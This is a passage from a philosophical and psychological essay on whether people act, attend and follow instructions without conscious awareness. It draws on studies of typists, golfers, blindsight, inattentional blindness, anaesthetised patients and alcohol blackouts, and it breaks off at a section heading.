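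It is harder to choose between the automatic and unconscious explanations. If the typist slows after a wrong key and not after a right one, something in her must register which key was due. This seems to be a state that represents what she is to do and guides her in doing it, so by our definition it may be an unconscious intention. A defender of the automatic explanation can answer that a thermostat also registers the difference between the temperature and its setting. The comparison is less convincing for a typist, whose "setting" changes about six times a second with the spelling of a word. On balance the experiment favours the unconscious explanation for keystrokes, though people who reserve the word "intention" for plans will want another name for what guides the keystrokes. The experiment gives no particular support to the divided explanation, because the slowing shows that the mistake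 had an effect but not that a separate consciousness noticed it.

Hierarchical control can explain fast harpsichord playing without Stewart's forgotten volitions or his unknown power. A beginner has to will each note because she has no trained process that could handle a phrase. With practice, she can will a phrase and leave the notes to such a process. This process isn't an unknown power, because she built it by practising and her intention determines what it does.

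A typist can also interrupt her typing. In 1982 Logan had typists stop as soon as they received a signal, and they usually did so within a letter or two, often in the middle of a word. So a typist controls her fingers without deciding on each keystroke. Similarly, as the harpsichord player speeds up, she may go from controlling single notes to controlling whole phrases, with a mixture of the two in between.

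Hamilton's similar theory worked only for very fast acts, but in the two-loop theory the size of the unit depends on what the person has practised. A gear change can be a single unit for an experienced driver even if it takes a second. The theory also allows a person to will a single keystroke, as someone typing an unfamiliar password probably does.

### A hand behind a mirror

Stewart's balancer has to make unpredictable corrections that typing a familiar word doesn't require. *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects* (Fourneret and Jeannerod, 1998) reports a study of corrections roughly like the balancer's.

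People used a stylus to trace lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed them a line drawn by a computer. On normal trials this line matched the movement of the stylus. On others, the computer turned it left or right by up to 10 degrees, so people had to move the hand in the opposite direction to keep the visible line straight. They did this successfully, but when the experimenters asked afterwards which way the hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had deviated. Their answers stayed close to the direction of the line in the mirror.

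These people attended to the line, intended to make it go straight, and controlled it well, but they didn't know that they were moving the hand to one side. If Stewart had watched them, he would presumably have inferred that they willed the hand to move left and forgot this at once. Yet they were asked just after the movement, and they gave a definite wrong answer, where simple forgetting would lead one to expect "I don't know". The experiment therefore favours the automatic or the unconscious explanation of the correction. It doesn't exclude the possibility that they felt the hand go left and that the sight of a straight line then replaced the memory.

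People do notice larger disturbances. In *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people did a tracking task with no rotation, a rotation of 20 degrees or one of 60. They noticed the 60-degree rotation but couldn't tell the 20-degree rotation from none, although it made their tracking less accurate and changed the direction of their movements. When the experimenters removed the rotation partway through a movement, only the larger one left an after-effect. This is some evidence that an unnoticed correction works differently from a noticed one, rather than being the same process without the memory. But a larger rotation might leave a bigger after-effect whether or not people notice it.

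The order of events is also a problem for Stewart. In 1991 Umberto Castiello and colleagues had people reach for a lit target, then unexpectedly moved the light to another one. The participants had to call out as soon as they noticed, and they did so more than 200 milliseconds after the hand had begun to change course. Part of that gap is the time it takes to produce a sound. But if awareness of the change does come after the correction has begun, it can't have started the correction. The basketball player Larry Bird described something similar when he said that he had often passed the ball and only realised it a moment later.

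A single question about a whole movement may miss awareness that comes and goes. Oancea (2024), in *Measuring Conscious Monitoring and Metacognition of Motor Performance*, separates the start, middle and end of a reach. A similar method would at least show whether the balancer missed only how a correction began or knew nothing about it.

### What golfers say while they putt

Some researchers think that this line of work makes skilled people look more ignorant than they are. Christensen, Sutton and Bicknell, in *Memory systems and the control of skilled action*, argue that most skills never become fully automatic and that declarative memory, the kind whose contents people can state, contributes substantially to skilled performance. In earlier work with Doris McIlwain, Christensen and Sutton had proposed that experts use conscious control mostly for strategy and less for mechanics, because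 the mechanics stay much the same each time. A driver, for example, brakes with a fairly constant movement but always has to work out what the traffic is about to do.

If they are right, what an expert remembers should depend a good deal on what he is asked. A golfer may have nothing to say about his grip but clearly remember how he judged the distance. In one of Beilock and Carr's experiments, golfers had little to judge because every putt came from the same spot.

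Arsal and colleagues also objected that the question about the friend prompts the golfer to give a lesson, which he can put together from general knowledge of golf. They asked 52 students to say their thoughts aloud while putting. Half were strong players, with an average handicap of 4.4, and half were weaker players, with an average of 23.2 (a lower handicap means a better player). Each putt was from one or two metres, and the players changed position after every second putt.

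The stronger players voiced about six relevant thoughts per putt and the weaker ones about four. Both groups voiced more on longer putts, but the increase was larger among the stronger players, who also said more when they had just moved to a new position. If their putting had been fully automatic, they should have said little in every condition. Talking slowed the golfers down but didn't make them less accurate, so it probably didn't replace their usual way of putting with a worse one.

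This is good evidence that skilled golfers think while they putt, but it is compatible with hierarchical control. Arsal and colleagues recorded everything from the moment a player picked up the ball, about twenty seconds per putt, whereas the stroke takes perhaps one. The stronger players' extra thoughts were largely about strategy, such as the distance of the hole and how hard to hit the ball, which the outer loop handles. The two groups didn't differ significantly in thoughts about mechanics, which conflicts with the simple view that experts stop thinking about their movements and novices don't. Both groups averaged fewer than one such thought per putt, far short of one for each part of the swing. But nobody could describe each part aloud in a second, so the players' silence about their wrists proves little.

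A 2011 study by John Toner and Aidan Moran may lend some support to the forgetting explanation. They asked 18 expert golfers, immediately after the last of ten silent putts, what thoughts about the task they had been aware of. The golfers reported 39 in total, about two each. Players of similar ability in the other study had voiced about six while putting. Perhaps Toner and Moran's golfers also had about six and forgot most of them within seconds. But they had already putted at least fifteen times from the same place, so they may have had less to think about, and talking aloud may itself prompt thoughts that a silent golfer doesn't have. The reported thoughts were mostly about the putt, not decisions to move a particular muscle.

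Experts can still attend to their movements when they choose to. Beilock and colleagues found that experienced golfers putted worse when told to monitor one part of the stroke. Toner and Moran let golfers choose what to correct in their own technique, and found that they putted as well as before. A golfer who adjusts his own wrists seems to be making an automatic action voluntary again, as Hartley had said people could. He can probably report the adjustment accurately, but his report may not be true of the thousands of earlier strokes in which he did not adjust them.

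## Can people attend without knowing it?

When Beilock and her colleagues told golfers to monitor one part of their stroke, they assumed the golfers would know whether they were doing so. Mole (2008), in *Attention and Consciousness*, notes that we expect people to know what they are attending to without having to work it out. For example, a driver who is watching a cyclist would find it odd if a passenger had to tell her that she was watching him.

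This expectation could be wrong in two ways. The driver might attend to something she doesn't consciously see. Or she might see the road clearly but be unable to say where she was attending or what she picked out there.

### Attention in a blind field

To show that someone attends to a thing she can't see, an experimenter needs a measure of attention that doesn't depend on what she says. Michael Posner's cueing method provides one. A person keeps her eyes on the middle of a screen. A cue, such as an arrow or a flash, indicates one side, and she presses a button when a target appears a moment later. She is faster if the target appears where the cue indicated. Her eyes haven't moved, so the usual explanation is that her attention had already shifted there.

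Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz applied this method to a patient known as GY in *Attention without awareness in blindsight* (1999). Damage to his primary visual cortex had left him with no visual experience on his right side, yet he could guess surprisingly well what was there, a condition called blindsight. Mole reports that the idea for the research came from GY, who had remarked during an earlier experiment that he was directing his attention within the blind area.

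In some of these experiments, GY heard a series of tones and guessed whether a circle had appeared with them. He guessed faster and more accurately when a cue had indicated where the circle would appear. The cues helped even when they were in his blind field and faded in and out so gradually that he was sure he never noticed them. He said he would be "none the wiser" if the experimenters were not showing him any. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004) then found that a cue made him quicker to judge which way an unseen stimulus was tilted without making him less accurate, so he wasn't just answering more hastily in the cued place.

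In 2008 Mole accepted that GY was attending, but argued that GY was attending to a place and not to the circle. If you close one eye, stare at a printed cross and move the page until a dot beside the cross falls on your blind spot, the dot disappears. You notice it disappear because you are attending to the place where it was, but you aren't attending to the dot, since no information from it is reaching your brain. Mole added that GY was conscious of the place in the way you are conscious of the space behind your head even when you perceive nothing in it.

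Smithies points out in *Attention is Rational-Access Consciousness* that the two cases aren't closely comparable. Attending to your blind spot doesn't improve your processing of the dot, whereas GY processes whatever is at a place in his blind field better when he attends to that place. Kentridge replied to Mole that attention may select by location and still act on the object.

De Brigard and Prinz (2010), in *Attention and consciousness*, offered a better defence of Mole's conclusion. They suggested that attending to a place may make the brain cells that respond to that place more sensitive, recruit more such cells, or make GY readier to respond to anything there. Attention could do any of these without acting on the brain's representation of the circle itself. They gave the same answer to Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood, who, in *Attended but unseen*, looked for the effect in people with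 normal sight. In that experiment a ring hid a disc, much as in Dennett's example. The unseen disc made people quicker to detect a ring of the same colour, but only if an arrow had first pointed to the disc's location.

### One process or two?

Koch and Tsuchiya, in *Attention and consciousness*, used GY's results to help argue that attention and consciousness are separate processes. They say that attention copes with an excess of information by selecting a little of it, and they suppose that consciousness summarises the current situation for planning, language and reasoning. They infer that attention and consciousness must be different processes because their functions differ. That doesn't follow, because one process can have two functions, as when breathing out both gets rid of carbon dioxide and powers speech.

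Their evidence from afterimages is more persuasive. If you stare at a coloured patch and then look at a blank wall, you see a patch in the opposite colour. This afterimage is weaker and shorter if you attended to the original patch, and it is also weaker if the experimenter used another image to keep you from consciously seeing the patch. So attention weakens the afterimage while consciousness strengthens it, which would be hard to explain if they were one process. But two processes can have opposite effects even if one never occurs without the other, so this doesn't show that people can attend to what they don't see.

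Koch and Tsuchiya therefore also list cases of attention without consciousness and of consciousness without attention. People busy with a hard task in the centre of a screen can still tell whether a picture at the edge contains an animal, and they say they see the picture, though indistinctly. De Brigard and Prinz reply that these people still have a little attention to spare for it. Koch and Tsuchiya also mention driving home on automatic pilot, which they say needs neither conscious experience nor voluntary attention. Here they assume that the driver had no conscious experience of the drive, rather than having it and then forgetting it.

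Their most striking example of attention without consciousness is a study of invisible nudes. One eye saw a nude on one side of the display and a scrambled picture on the other, while vivid patterns shown to the other eye kept both from consciousness. People then did better with a target that appeared where the nude had been. For heterosexual participants, this happened only if the nude was of the opposite sex. De Brigard and Prinz admit that this is a more powerful challenge, because the nude attracted attention. They answer that it attracted attention to its *location*, but that attention did not then act on the representation of the nude. This answer is consistent, since something can attract attention before anyone attends to it, but it means that no experiment that only compares locations could persuade them.

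### The invisible rectangles

In 1994 Egly, Driver and Rafal separated attention to a place from attention to an object, using objects that people could see. They showed people two bars side by side and flashed one end of one bar. A target could then appear at the other end of the same bar or in the other bar, at the same distance from the flash. People responded faster when it was in the same bar, so the flash had apparently drawn attention to the whole bar.

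Norman, Heywood and Kentridge tested this in *Object-Based Attention Without Awareness* (2013), using rectangles that nobody could see. They filled a screen with a grid of small striped patches. The stripes inside two rectangles were at right angles to the stripes outside, and every 30 milliseconds all the patches turned by 90 degrees. At that speed people see only flickering lines or crosses. Ten volunteers then saw a white disc flash in one of several gaps in the grid, followed by a red or green disc, and pressed a button to report the second disc's colour.

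On average they took 457 milliseconds when the coloured disc appeared in the same place as the white one. They took 483 when it appeared at the other end of the same invisible rectangle, and 489 when it was equally far away but in the other rectangle.

Nobody mentioned any rectangles afterwards. The researchers then slowed the flicker to reveal the rectangles, and gave the volunteers another 384 trials at full speed, half of them without rectangles. The volunteers couldn't tell which trials had rectangles. This is unusually good evidence that they hadn't just seen the rectangles and forgotten them. The display lasted almost a second on average, and they could answer as soon as they saw a rectangle, so they would have had to forget it while still looking at it.

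The evidence that they were *attending* to the rectangles is weaker, since it is a difference of six milliseconds. Norman and colleagues say that effects of this size are normal even with visible objects, and they found the advantage again in another twenty people. But in *How Prevalent Is Object-Based Attention?*, Pilz, Roggeveen and colleagues (2012) tested 180 people with visible rectangles and found the effect small and inconsistent. With standard statistics, it appeared only when the rectangles were horizontal. *Neural mechanisms of object prioritization in vision* notes that recent studies also challenge the usual interpretation, that attention spreads automatically along the cued object. If something else makes people faster, Norman and colleagues have shown only that unseen rectangles affect us, which is less surprising.

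In *Attention to Unseen Objects*, Mole (2014) nevertheless withdrew his earlier view because of the experiment. He argued that the invisible rectangles determine which region attention goes to, so it makes no sense to deny that people attend to them. He also argued that the result refutes several theories of what attention is.

One of these is Smithies's theory that attention makes information available for the *rational* control of thought and action. Smithies describes a man with blindsight who could turn his wrist correctly to put a card into a tilted slot, but said he was moving "by chance". The tilt of the slot guided his hand but gave him no reason he could recognise for turning it. Smithies concludes that information must be conscious before attention can make it available for rational control. Mole objects that Norman's volunteers attended to the rectangles and still had no rational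 access to them. Smithies can answer that an unconscious process with some of the effects of attention isn't attention, though he sees that this might become a dispute about the word "attention".

The disagreement is partly about what "attention" means. If attention is just selection for further processing, then GY very probably attends to things he can't see, and Norman's volunteers may well too. But Smithies has identified a real difference. The rectangles made people slightly faster at something they were already doing, and nobody in the experiment could have used them to decide what to do.

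Everyday speech doesn't settle which definition is right, because people's descriptions apparently depend on the contrast the question offers. Mole asked sixteen women how they would describe a mother who wakes at her baby's cry but sleeps through similar noises. Twelve thought it natural to say that she was conscious of the cry but not paying attention to it, and only one that she was paying attention without being conscious of it. De Brigard and Prinz then asked some of their friends about the same mother, offering the word "hear" instead of "attend". Most said that she heard the cry but wasn't conscious of it.

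Mole raises a similar objection to Prinz's own theory. Prinz identifies attention with the processes that make information available to working memory, which holds information briefly while we use it. He thinks that perceptions become conscious when this happens. Mole replies that there is no sign of the rectangles in anyone's memory, since even people's guesses contained no information about them. Mole allows that Prinz could keep his account of consciousness if he stopped calling the process "attention".

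Mole thinks attention is essentially connected with agency. On his theory, someone does a thing attentively only if her understanding of it guides her in doing it. But the rectangles are an awkward example for his theory too, because the volunteers' task was to identify a colour, and their understanding of that task didn't include any rectangles. Norman and colleagues describe the selection as automatic, not voluntary.

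Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory Needs Attention*, accept that attention isn't enough for consciousness, but argue that every kind of consciousness requires some form of attention. If they are right, people can attend to something without being conscious of it. Fuentes and Valle-Inclán (2026), in *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access*, used mirrors to show a cue to one eye and then a target to the same eye or the other one. People couldn't reliably tell which eye had received the stimuli, but they responded faster when the cue and target went to the same eye. This happened when the target came 100 milliseconds after the cue, but not at shorter or longer intervals.

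This result is compatible even with Mole's earlier view, because people may have seen the cue without knowing which eye it came through. Mole had pointed out in 2008 that we can know what we are attending to without noticing the feature that drew our attention to it. For instance, people find a target faster when it appears more suddenly than the things around it, without realising that anything appeared suddenly.

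*What makes us conscious of our own agency?* rejects the idea that people become conscious of their own acting when they attend to a representation of it, on the grounds that Norman's volunteers in the rectangle experiment attended to something without becoming conscious of it. This shows at most that attention isn't sufficient by itself for consciousness. A flash that captures attention for a fraction of a second is also very different from a pianist's decision to attend to her left hand.

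### Where did you look?

People can also lose track of their attention among things they see clearly. This is easiest to check with eye movements, which a camera can record. We move our eyes about three times a second, mostly towards whatever we are attending to.

In 2016 Melissa Võ, Avigael Aizenman and Jeremy Wolfe showed people a scene for three seconds, then sometimes asked them to click on twelve places where they thought they had just looked. Later, they showed them new scenes and asked them to click where someone else would look. With natural scenes, people located their own fixations better than chance, but no better than they guessed another person's. With artificial scenes, they were slightly better at locating their own. They seem to have had almost no privileged access to where they had looked, and to have relied on common sense about which parts of a picture are interesting.

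Alasdair Clarke and colleagues (2017) found much the same using three other methods. In one experiment, people searched a scene for an object, then saw two eye-movement paths and tried to pick out their own. They could do this only if the other path came from someone who had been searching for a different object. In another, people looked at a scene, named some of the things in it, and then said whether they had looked directly at a particular object. Their answers depended much more on whether they had named the object than on whether they had looked at it. In the last experiment, people made an eye movement to a single target and then watched a replay of either that movement or someone else's. They couldn't tell whose it was, even when the movement had overshot the target and needed a correction.

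The people who named objects behaved rather like Logan and Crump's typists, who judged their typing by what appeared on the screen. They based their answers on their memory of the object, which was good evidence.

Forgetting could explain some of these results. Someone who looks at a scene for three seconds makes perhaps nine eye movements, and could have been aware of each one but forgotten most of them. Forgetting is a poorer explanation of the results for a single movement, which people had made just before they watched the replay. But the replay shows the movement from outside, so people might not recognise it even if they were aware of making it. Someone might likewise fail to recognise her own walk on film, although she knows when she is walking.

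A study by Sébastien Marti, Laurie Bayet and Stanislas Dehaene (2015) gives a more favourable picture. After each search, they asked people to indicate where their eyes had gone. People correctly reported some of their eye movements, missed others, and reported some they had never made. The researchers suggest that in these last cases people had moved their attention without moving their eyes. If so, those reports were accurate about attention, and people may know more about what they attend to than a comparison with their recorded eye movements indicates. This is only a suggestion, however, and people who were guessing would also report eye movements they had never made.

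### Using a letter and losing it

In 2015, Hui Chen and Brad Wyble tested whether people can report a feature they have just used. On each trial, volunteers saw one letter and three digits and reported where the letter was. After more than 150 trials, they were unexpectedly asked which letter it had been and given four choices. The letter had disappeared only a moment earlier, but they did about as well as if they had picked an answer at random. When the same question came up on the next trial, most of them got it right.

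Chen and Wyble call this *attribute amnesia*. They argue that the volunteers were aware of the letter but failed to store it because they had never needed to in 150 trials. This is some of the best evidence for the forgetting explanation. The volunteers attended to the letter long enough to find it, but too briefly, or in the wrong way, to remember it. This also helps explain how Stewart's balancer could attend to the rods and still forget his corrections.

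There are two other ways to interpret the result. Reading and understanding an unexpected question takes time, and may make people forget something they would otherwise have remembered. Or the volunteers may have noticed that one of the characters was a letter without consciously identifying which letter it was, just as someone looking for a red coat in a crowd can find it without seeing what kind of coat it is. In that case, they had not forgotten the letter's identity, because they were never conscious of it.

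The jump on the next trial is important on any of these interpretations, because the volunteers' expectation of being asked had changed. If a driver's husband questions her about her gear changes on Monday, she may remember many of Tuesday's, even if she was just as aware of them on Monday.

### The gorilla

If attended letters can disappear so quickly, unattended things might disappear even faster. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock asked people to judge which arm of a cross was longer. On the third or fourth trial, another shape appeared beside the cross for a fifth of a second, and about a quarter of people failed to report it. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris ran a better-known experiment in which many people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*.

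In 1999 Jeremy Wolfe proposed calling inattentional blindness inattentional *amnesia* instead. He suggested that people consciously see unattended things while those things are in view, but remember only what they attend to. On this view, people saw the gorilla but didn't remember it when the experimenter asked.

Smithies gives two reasons to doubt that people consciously saw the gorilla and then forgot it. People don't usually forget something like a gorilla, and it stayed in view for several seconds, during which one would expect some reaction. He adds that pilots about to land in a flight simulator have failed to react to another aircraft blocking the runway. A pilot who consciously saw the aircraft would have had every reason to act before he could forget it. Smithies's own view is that people may consciously experience the unattended thing but be unable to use that experience in reasoning,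 action or speech. That explains the pilots, but it would explain any other failure to react too, and it is hard to see what could count against it.

The direct test is to ask people during the event, but the question makes them expect something, so they notice it. In 2015 Emily Ward and Brian Scholl avoided this problem by telling people who were tracking moving shapes to report anything unexpected immediately. People who had learned to expect one kind of extra object still missed a different kind, and didn't report it even while it was crossing the screen. This is strong evidence against Wolfe's account, at least for events lasting several seconds, because anyone who saw the object would have had to forget it continuously.

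These people may still have seen something. Makaela Nartker and colleagues (2025) tested thousands of people online and included trials without an unexpected shape to measure how willing people were to say "yes". People were reluctant to say they had noticed something, and those who said they had noticed nothing could still guess the shape's position, colour or form better than chance. Nartker and colleagues think this suggests that many of these people were faintly aware of the shape. But GY also guesses better than chance while denying that he sees anything, so good guessing may instead reflect unconscious perception.

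Both findings could be right. Ward and Scholl's volunteers may have had an impression too faint to count as seeing something unexpected. If so, whether a person says "I didn't notice it" depends partly on how much she thinks she must experience to count as noticing. The same applies to the drivers who didn't mention the motorcycle, and to anyone who says she didn't notice making a decision.

Mole identified a deeper problem in 2008. If a person wasn't aware of something, experimenters usually conclude that she wasn't attending to it, and they judge what she was aware of by what she knows. These methods alone can't distinguish a person who didn't experience the gorilla from one who did but gained no knowledge from the experience. Cueing experiments measure attention separately from awareness, which is why the arguments about GY have made more progress.

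### A sketch of one's own attention

Michael Graziano's *attention schema theory* tries to explain why people usually know what they are attending to and why they sometimes don't. To control an arm, the brain keeps a simplified model of where the arm is and how it is moving. Graziano argues that the brain controls attention with a similar model, which he calls the attention schema. A model can be useful for control without most of the details, so the attention schema contains nothing about nerve cells or competing signals. It represents attention as a kind of inner grasp that a person has of things. According to Graziano, people are describing this grasp when they say that they are aware of an apple.

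On this theory, a person's reports about her attention can be only as accurate as the model. When the brain attends to something and the model does not represent that attention, she attends without awareness, as GY seems to. Graziano predicts that people can still attend to something they are unaware of but will control that attention badly, just as people who lose the sense of where an arm is can still move it, but move it badly.

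Several experiments support the prediction. In 1997 Peter McCormick showed people a flash on one side of a screen before a target that usually appeared on the other side. When people noticed the flash, they shifted their attention to the other side, but when it was too faint to notice, it drew their attention to its own side. In 2006 Yoshiaki Tsushima and colleagues gave people a task in the centre of a screen, surrounded by distracting moving dots. Movement too weak to detect disrupted the task more than movement people could see, apparently because they could suppress only the movement they saw. In 2016 Taylor Webb, Hope Kean and Graziano reported that people attended to a visual cue whether or not they were aware of it, but that without awareness their attention was less stable over time and depended more on how strongly the cue stood out from its background.

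These results show that people control their attention less well when they are unaware of the *stimulus*. Graziano's theory is about a model of *attention*, but other theories predict the same results without one. If only conscious information is available for planning, as Smithies and many psychologists believe, then McCormick's volunteers couldn't use an unseen flash to plan a shift to the other side, whether or not the brain kept a model of its own attention.

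In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano tested whether the model is useful by training an artificial neural network to keep a movable window of attention on a target. The network learned to do this well when it had a signal describing the window's current state, and did badly without it. This makes it more plausible that a brain would have such a model, but the result is not evidence that human awareness consists in having one.

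### Turning attention inward

Smithies, like many philosophers, describes introspection as turning our attention towards our own experience. A familiar problem is that attending to an experience may produce it. He compares this to thinking that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever you open the door. Eric Schwitzgebel tried to avoid this problem by giving people a beeper and asking what they had been experiencing just *before* it went off. In *Vicarious attention, degrees of enhancement, and the contents of consciousness*, Lopez (2022) describes the results as mixed, and thinks they favour a moderate view, on which we experience some of the things we aren't attending to.

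The experiments on attention raise a different problem. Even if attending to a mental state doesn't change it, the person needs to know which state she is attending to. If someone asks our driver to attend to her decision the next time she changes gear, she may instead attend to the feel of the lever, or to the thought that she ought to be deciding something about now, and sincerely report a decision. Clarke's volunteers made this kind of mistake when they said they had looked at whatever they had named.

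People can also stop attending to something without noticing. Jonathan Schooler and colleagues asked readers to press a key whenever they caught their minds wandering from the page. The experimenters also interrupted them at random, and found some whose minds had wandered but who hadn't pressed the key. When asked, these readers could say what they had been thinking about, but they hadn't noticed that they were no longer attending to the book. Someone trying to observe her own thinking could drift off in the same way and mistake the next thing that comes to mind for part of what she was observing.

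GY's cues and Norman's discs lasted a fraction of a second, and nobody would expect to keep track of every eye movement. But deliberate attention that lasts several seconds is much easier to know about. An operator watching an empty radar screen knows that he is watching it. He may know this because he intends to watch it, not because he has observed himself doing so, just as Anscombe's shopper knows what he is buying. But then he knows best where he *means* to attend, and his attention may in fact have been elsewhere for the past half-minute.

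If Graziano is right, someone who introspects consults a simplified account of her own attention. This account is likely to be accurate about large and lasting facts, such as whether she is thinking about her sister or the road, because errors there would make attention hard to control. There is less reason to expect it to record brief shifts or their causes. So her report that she was attending to the engine deserves more trust than her report that a change in its sound drew her attention.

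The camera showed which reports about eye movements were wrong, but there is no comparable recording of attention to a thought. If the driver attends to the feel of the lever and takes it for a decision, she can check only by attending again, and she may well make the same mistake.

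## Can someone follow an instruction and remember nothing of it?

Some surgical patients squeeze an anaesthetist's hand when she asks them to, and later remember nothing of it. They are easier to study than the driver in one respect, because the anaesthetist felt the squeeze and knows when it happened. It is harder to find out whether the patient intended to squeeze and was conscious of doing so.

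### A cuff on one arm

Anaesthetists often give a muscle relaxant along with the drugs that are meant to make a patient unconscious. The relaxant paralyses her, which makes it easier to put a breathing tube into her windpipe, but it doesn't put her to sleep. If the other drugs are too weak, she could be awake with no way of showing it. In 1977 Michael Tunstall published a method of checking for this, the *isolated forearm technique*. Pandit's *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025) explains the procedure:

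1. The anaesthetist gives the drugs that should make the patient unconscious.
2. She inflates a cuff on one arm until blood stops flowing into the forearm.
3. She injects the relaxant, which reaches the rest of the body but not that forearm.
4. Once little relaxant is left in the blood, she can let the cuff down. By stimulating the nerves to each hand, she confirms that one is paralysed and the other is not.
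5. She tells the patient to move the free hand.

Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, tried this on 260 adults just after the breathing tube went in. Twelve (4.6%) responded, and five of those squeezed again to signal pain. When the researchers questioned 253 of the patients after surgery, none remembered anything from the operation.

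The patients who responded were younger than the rest, so a second study recruited only people aged 18 to 40. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022), in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, found that 37 of 338 responded, or 11%. Women did so about twice as often as men. Patients were less likely to respond if they had received anaesthetic continuously until the tube was inserted, as one would expect if the others were too lightly anaesthetised. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), about half of those who responded also signalled pain. Nobody remembered the commands, though one person clearly remembered the surgery.

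Earlier studies had found much higher rates. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 studies and counted 393 responses among 1,131 patients, or 35%. Most of these studies were of poor quality, and nearly half of the drug combinations they tested were light. Researchers asked 485 of the patients about their memories, and 30 remembered something.

### Is a squeeze more than a reaction?

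Anaesthetists call the state of these patients "connected consciousness", but an anaesthetist who feels a squeeze has observed only responsiveness. The review *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* distinguishes among *responsiveness*, which is an outward reaction; *consciousness*, which is experience of any kind; and *connectedness*, which is experience of one's surroundings.

A patient might react to a voice without understanding it, so Lennertz and colleagues also said something nonsensical. If patients merely reacted to a voice, about as many should have squeezed only after the nonsense as only after the command. Thirteen squeezed only after the command and four only after the nonsense. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty, so this is moderate evidence that some of them understood. Most of the other patients who responded presumably squeezed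 after both, and they may have understood nothing.

The question about pain is more demanding. To obey "squeeze my hand twice if you are experiencing pain", a patient has to understand the condition, tell whether she is in pain and squeeze the right number of times. If she can do all this, something in her represents what she is to do and guides her hand, so by our definition she has an intention. But nobody can check her answer, because a patient who squeezes twice for no reason looks just like one in pain. A better question would be one whose answer the anaesthetist already knows, such as whether the patient has a brother.

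In a newer experiment, *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*, Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues (2024) anaesthetised 25 healthy volunteers, lowered the dose, gave them a painful stimulus and then asked them questions with a fixed choice of answers. Brain scans showed stronger connections between the areas that handle sound and those that handle movement in the ten who responded than in the others, which fits the idea that the ten heard the questions and acted on them. But the study was small, and merely reacting to a voice would also require a connection between hearing and movement.

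Pandit is more sceptical about what the squeezes mean, because these patients move when told to but rarely of their own accord. A person who woke up during surgery, in pain and with one working hand, would surely try to attract attention. By contrast, patients who have had no relaxant may jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies of 300 such patients, none moved on command, even when the anaesthetic was fairly light. If light anaesthesia simply left some people conscious and able to follow commands, it should do so with or without a relaxant.

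Pandit proposes that paralysis itself rouses the brain. The brain sends out commands to move but gets no feedback that the muscles have moved, and this mismatch makes the cortex more active. A patient whose body is almost entirely paralysed is therefore more alert than an unparalysed patient on the same dose of anaesthetic. Pandit leaves open whether her squeeze is voluntary or conscious, and he admits that he devised the theory to fit facts already known.

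He also mentions a simpler explanation, that patients in these studies know in advance that someone will tell them to move a hand. A patient who agrees before the operation to squeeze when asked already has an intention to do so. Under the anaesthetic, the voice may only trigger what she has already decided to do, much as seeing the office door may have triggered Mele's unlocking of it. That would also explain some of the squeezes after nonsense, since a drowsy patient might remember only that she should squeeze when somebody speaks to her. On this account, her earlier intention still guides her hand, but she need not form a new one or be aware of the old one.

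The anaesthetised patient can use the command to control her hand, so she has at least part of what access consciousness requires, but she may not be able to use it for anything else. Similarly, people with blindsight seldom act on an unseen stimulus unless someone prompts them. But GY, who had blindsight, could say that he saw nothing, while an anaesthetised patient can't tell us whether she feels anything. Some patients signal pain when asked, so it seems reasonable to think that some of them are in pain, and a hospital would be reckless to assume otherwise.

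### Conversations that nobody remembers

Talking is better evidence of consciousness than squeezing a hand. Doctors often give midazolam, a sedative related to Valium, for unpleasant procedures that don't require general anaesthesia. During the procedure, a patient may chat to the doctor, complain that the instrument hurts more than it did a minute ago and turn over when asked. An hour later she may remember none of this and ask when the procedure is going to start.

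Midazolam and related drugs mainly prevent people from storing new memories. In a 1990 review, Mohamed Ghoneim and Steven Mewaldt concluded that people who had taken such drugs could still repeat a string of digits and remember what they had learned beforehand, but retained new information poorly. The patient who says that the pain has got worse has as much memory as Hamilton thought consciousness requires, although she will soon completely forget saying it.

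Patients might seem to have been properly anaesthetised because they have forgotten that the anaesthetic was inadequate. In a 1993 study that Linassi and colleagues include, 32 women had major gynaecological surgery under midazolam and a strong painkiller. Twenty-three responded to commands during the operation, but only three remembered anything afterwards. The study's author suggested calling the result "general amnesia" instead of general anaesthesia.

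Propofol, the most common drug for starting an anaesthetic, can also affect memory at doses that leave people responsive. The review *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes an experiment in which 25 volunteers did a listening task on a low dose. They kept responding, but the drug weakened communication between another brain region and the hippocampus, which is essential for storing memories of events. The amount of weakening was related to how well they later remembered the material.

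Alcohol can do the same. In a *blackout*, a drunk person stays awake and active but later remembers nothing of a period that may last hours. When Aaron White and colleagues surveyed 772 American students in 2002, many had learned from other people that they had done complicated things in a blackout, such as driving a car. James's epileptic diner, who paid for a meal he later knew nothing about, is a similar case, but nobody tested what he could remember while he was eating.

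Donald Goodwin and colleagues ran such a test on drinkers in 1970. They gave men, most of them alcoholics, about a pint of bourbon over four hours. As the men drank, the researchers showed them memorable things, including toys and scenes from erotic films, and asked about them two minutes later, half an hour later and the next day. Half of the men remembered nothing after half an hour or the next day, though most of them could describe what they had seen after two minutes.

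Supporting the forgetting explanation requires this comparison of early and late answers. The early answers make it very likely that the men had been conscious of the films. They are weaker evidence that the men were conscious of every *act* they performed, because Goodwin asked what they had seen, not what they had done. A man who drives home in a blackout may change gear as automatically as our driver does, and also forget the whole journey.

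The timescale also differs from Stewart's. A drunk man who can describe a film two minutes later has a memory that lasts thousands of times longer than the 30 milliseconds between Stewart's volitions. His forgetting also has a known cause, alcohol, which is absent in the harpsichord player. Blackouts show that people can consciously do things and completely forget them, but not that healthy people do this with every movement of a thumb.

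### A drug that only erases memory

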